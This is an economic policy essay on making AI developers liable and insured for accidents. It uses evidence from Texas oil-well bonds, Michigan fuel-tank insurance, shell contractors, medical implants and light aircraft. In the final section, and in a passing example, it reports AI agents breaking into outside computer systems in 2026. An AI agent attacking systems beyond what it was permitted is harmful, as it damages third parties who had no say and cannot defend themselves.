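Compulsory insurance would have more effect, but probably by closing the company, since full cover would cost at least $50 million a year even with the safeguard. a16z would see this as a barrier to competition, while Weil would say the premium showed that the business's risks exceeded its value. Weil has the better argument for a model that could cause a $10 billion accident, because the damage doesn't depend on the developer's size. But very few start-ups have such a model, so this is not a reason to make the others buy the same cover.

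The European Union's directive allows member states to set up funds to compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent, but doesn't require them to. The funds should preferably not use public money. If the money came from the rest of the industry, careful start-ups could end up paying for a careless one's accident.

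## What other industries show about liability, insurance and small firms

Economists have measured how new liability and insurance rules changed companies in older industries, several of which have many small firms. Nobody has yet done this for AI companies, but the earlier results bear on whether making companies pay for harm improves safety, drives out small competitors or slows innovation.

### Texas oil producers who had to post bonds

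Oil producers have to plug wells that stop producing, because the wells can still pollute groundwater. But a producer with few assets could go bankrupt and leave its wells to the state. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer, not just some as before, to post a bond, a financial guarantee that the state could claim if the producer didn't clean up.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the results. The state had assigned each producer a month for renewing its yearly licence, and each had to post a bond at its first renewal from March 2002 onwards. For a year, some producers therefore had bonds while others did not, and none had chosen which group to be in.

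Four in five of these firms earned less than about $1.05 million a year, and one in five earned less than $27,000. The table, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, shows the share of established producers that left the industry each year (March to February).

| Size of producer | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 (bonds begin) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 10.0% | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
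| Second fifth | 8.4% | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 6.0% | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 5.0% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 5.3% | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

A national shock, such as a change in oil prices, probably didn't cause the 2002 jump in exits, because producers in neighbouring Louisiana didn't leave in similar numbers. The rule raised the exit rate in Texas by 7.5 percentage points, measured against Louisiana.

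Pollution fell too. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by producers leaving the industry dropped from about 16 a month to about three. Nearly all of this drop came from small producers, whose violations of water protection rules also fell by about a third. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by 69%, or by 51% in the comparison with Louisiana. The evidence on pollution is somewhat weaker than that on exits, because it mostly compares the years before and after the law. But Boomhower checked the regulator's other rule changes from 2001 and 2002 and found them mainly procedural.

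The rule reduced Texas's oil production much less than it reduced the number of producers. Small producers cut their output by about 5% when their bonds came due. Many sold their leases, especially the better ones, and most of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, but Boomhower thinks that production may have done society more harm than good.

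In Texas, the rule drove out dangerous producers as well as small ones, and the two groups overlapped. Small producers had broken the water rules about three times as often per lease as the industry as a whole. Bond premiums also depended partly on a producer's safety record, and the producers with the worst records left, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Some careful small producers probably left too, because the price of a bond includes the insurer's overheads, which are hard to afford on $27,000 a year.

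The bonds were too small to cover cleanup costs. A company with 100 wells had to post $250,000, or $2,500 per well, but the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* puts the usual cost of plugging and cleaning up an abandoned well at $20,000 to $40,000. A company with 1,000 wells posted the same $250,000, a flaw the Texas House Research Organization noted in its analysis of a bill to change the amounts.

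The number of wells in Texas whose operators had lost their licences fell from 18,000 in 2002 to 7,000 in 2010, but rose again to 9,715 by August 2015, according to the law firm Graves Dougherty Hearon & Moody's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*. The state was also paying to plug wells, so the bonds don't account for all of the fall. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas’s orphaned well count continues to grow, contaminating land and water* describes how well-funded companies sell ageing wells, which pass through several buyers to an operator that can't afford to plug them. A compulsory AI policy that covered only a small part of the possible damage could leave a similar gap between the damage and the money available to pay for it.

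### Fuel tanks under private insurance and a state fund

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can leak into water supplies. More than 30 American states have run funds that pay for the cleanup. These funds rarely charge owners of leak-prone tanks more than owners of safe ones, much like the insurer in the running example that sets its premium by revenue alone.

Michigan closed its state fund for tank leaks to new claims in the 1990s, and tank owners had to turn to private insurers. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* that the switch reduced leaks by more than a fifth. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before an accident. *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*, a summary published by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, says the switch prevented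 more than 3,000 leaks in Michigan over eight years. At an average of $125,000 per cleanup, that saved about $400 million.

Tank insurance is better evidence for risk-based pricing than cyber insurance, where insurers struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. A tank insurer can ask how old a tank is and how it was built, and it knows that replacing a bad tank reduces the risk. But the $400 million includes only the cleanup costs that Michigan avoided, not what owners spent on new tanks.

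The study also compares two ways of paying for leaks, so it doesn't show that insured owners are more careful than uninsured owners who could pay for their own accidents. For AI, it is most clearly a reason for caution about shared funds like the one Friedman proposed, in which developers would contribute mostly according to their size.

Many petrol stations are small businesses. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that fines after a leak do too little because small owners can escape them through bankruptcy, and that owners ignore official requirements to manage the risk. Insurance can succeed where these policies fail because owners pay the premium before anything leaks.

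### Avoiding liability by staying small

Companies can also respond to liability by moving dangerous work to a firm with little to lose. In 1973, Allied Chemical hired Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees, to make the pesticide Kepone. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and both companies illegally discharged the pesticide into the James River in Virginia. The government fined Life Sciences $3.8 million but never collected it, because the company was by then worth $32.

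Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this behaviour across the American economy by studying the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980. They focused on hazards that make workers ill many years after exposure, when a small firm may no longer exist to be sued. They concluded that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20%. They inferred this from where small firms appeared and did not follow dangerous work from one company to another.

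Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, tested the idea using data on injuries from chemical spills between 1987 and 1995. Some American states made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up contaminated sites, while others required proof of negligence. Strict liability appeared to reduce injuries once the economists accounted for the fact that states with serious spills were more likely to adopt it. Before that adjustment, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as comparable states.

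Alberini and Austin also found signs that dangerous work had moved to small firms. In states with strict liability, a 1% increase in the number of small plants was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no clear difference. In states with negligence rules, injuries rose with the number of larger plants instead. This fits Ringleb and Wiggins's account, but the evidence is indirect because Alberini and Austin counted a plant as small if it had fewer than 20 employees, regardless of its owner's wealth. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* concluded that small firms may have specialised in riskier work but that their number had not necessarily grown, which casts doubt on the 20% figure.

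Oil shipping is a stronger challenge. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress and many states greatly increased shippers' liability. Industry observers predicted that the major oil companies would leave American waters to operators with old ships and no money. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks 2002) found that the majors instead carried more of their own oil than before.

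Brooks explains this with a numerical example, given here in millions of dollars. A shipment is worth $100 million if it arrives, and an accident does $1 billion of damage. Careful shipping costs $10 million and has a 1% chance of an accident, while careless shipping costs $2 million and has a 2% chance. An oil company that can pay for the damage does best by being careful, and expects to earn $79 million. A contractor worth $500 million would pay only about half the damage, so it does best by being careless. Together, the two companies would expect to earn $86 million, so hiring the contractor is worthwhile.

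Now suppose a court might make the oil company pay whatever the contractor can't. Hiring the contractor is then worthwhile only if the chance of such a ruling is below 70%, or below about 57% if the accident would do $2 billion of damage. Greater liability can therefore lead a company to do dangerous work itself, if courts are likely enough to hold it responsible for its contractors.

Other shipowners did try to limit what they could lose. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) reports that single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of that period came before the spill, so the new laws can't explain the whole rise. Both findings could be true, since the majors may have taken over more shipping while independent owners split their fleets into single-ship companies.

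The lesson for AI is that companies should be liable for the dangerous work they commission. Otherwise, a large developer could avoid liability by hiring a contractor with few assets to test its riskiest agents. To prevent this, California's SB 1047 would have required courts to look past corporate structures designed to avoid liability.

### When liability slows innovation

Start-ups and their investors warn that liability will slow AI development. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that liability reduced innovation among American manufacturers only when its costs were very high. At low to moderate levels, higher liability costs went with more innovation. At the average level, liability raised research and development spending, relative to a company's size, by 15%.

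The increase came more from research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were trying to design safer goods. But Viscusi and Moore compared companies that differed in many other ways, so their results are less convincing than those of a study that follows a sudden change in the law. "Very high" also describes costs among manufacturers decades ago, so Congress can't use it to determine how much liability would be too much for AI.

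Medical implants show how liability can seriously damage innovation. Vitek, a small company that made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in the implants and had far more money. DuPont and other suppliers earned very little from implants, so they stopped selling materials to many implant makers.

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo's *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others, while patenting by the suppliers of implant materials didn't change significantly. In 1998, Congress protected most of these suppliers from product liability lawsuits over implants. Patents are an imperfect measure of useful inventions, but the comparison group makes this stronger evidence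 than Viscusi and Moore's.

The case supports the start-ups' argument that liability for large AI developers could hurt the small companies that build on their models. However, a developer that sells access to its model earns much more from those companies than DuPont earned from implants, so it would probably raise its prices before it stopped selling. The developer of a free open model is more like DuPont, because it may earn nothing from the products others build with it and could avoid the risk by not releasing the model.

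Light aircraft are a less clear case. American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and they blamed the drop on lawsuits over old planes. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, started again, and the industry's deliveries reached about 2,800 in 2000.

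The Act probably helped, but deliveries were still less than a sixth of their 1978 level. Recessions, fuel prices and a large supply of used planes had also hurt sales, and simply comparing the years before and after 1994 can't separate these causes. Deliveries don't measure innovation, since a manufacturer can sell more planes without improving them.

Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that an aircraft became less likely to have an accident once it was old enough for the Act to protect its manufacturer from liability. They suggest that owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect compensation. A business that uses AI agents might also take more care, but a third party whose computers an agent attacks can do little to prevent the attack.

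### How far these results apply to AI

Financial incentives worked best in Texas and Michigan, where insurers priced the risk before an accident happened. They could look at a producer's record of violations or the age of a tank. The harms were also common and cost fairly little. The Cato Institute reports an Environmental Protection Agency estimate that American fuel tanks had 6,300 new leaks a year, so insurers had plenty of claims to learn from.

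Insurers have no comparable record for AI catastrophes. If each of five frontier developers had a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident every year, an insurer covering all five would wait an average of about 20 years for its first claim. Boomhower could detect an improvement among thousands of producers, but researchers couldn't detect one among five developers, even if an insurance requirement halved the risk.

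AI technology also changes much faster. A steel tank behaves roughly the same from one year to the next, so old claims remain useful. Michigan's savings built up over eight years, and an AI developer might replace its models many times in that period.

The possible damage from AI is also much larger. The accident in the running example would cost as much as 80,000 average tank cleanups, or cleaning up nearly 13 years of leaks across the country. Exxon could afford about $2 billion to restore the environment after its spill and more than $300 million in private settlements, but no AI developer could pay for the worst AI accidents. Nuclear power is closer to AI in this respect, but its shared fund remains untested.

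The Texas results also give little reason to require the same bond from every AI company. Small oil producers were more dangerous per lease than large ones, but the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 came from some of the largest developers. A rule that put many start-ups out of business might therefore remove very little of the catastrophic risk.

Customers could also lose more when an AI start-up closes than when a small oil producer does. When a Texan producer sold its lease, a larger company could pump the same oil, and thousands of other producers remained. An AI start-up may offer a product that nobody else makes. If its customers moved to the few frontier developers, those companies would face even less competition.
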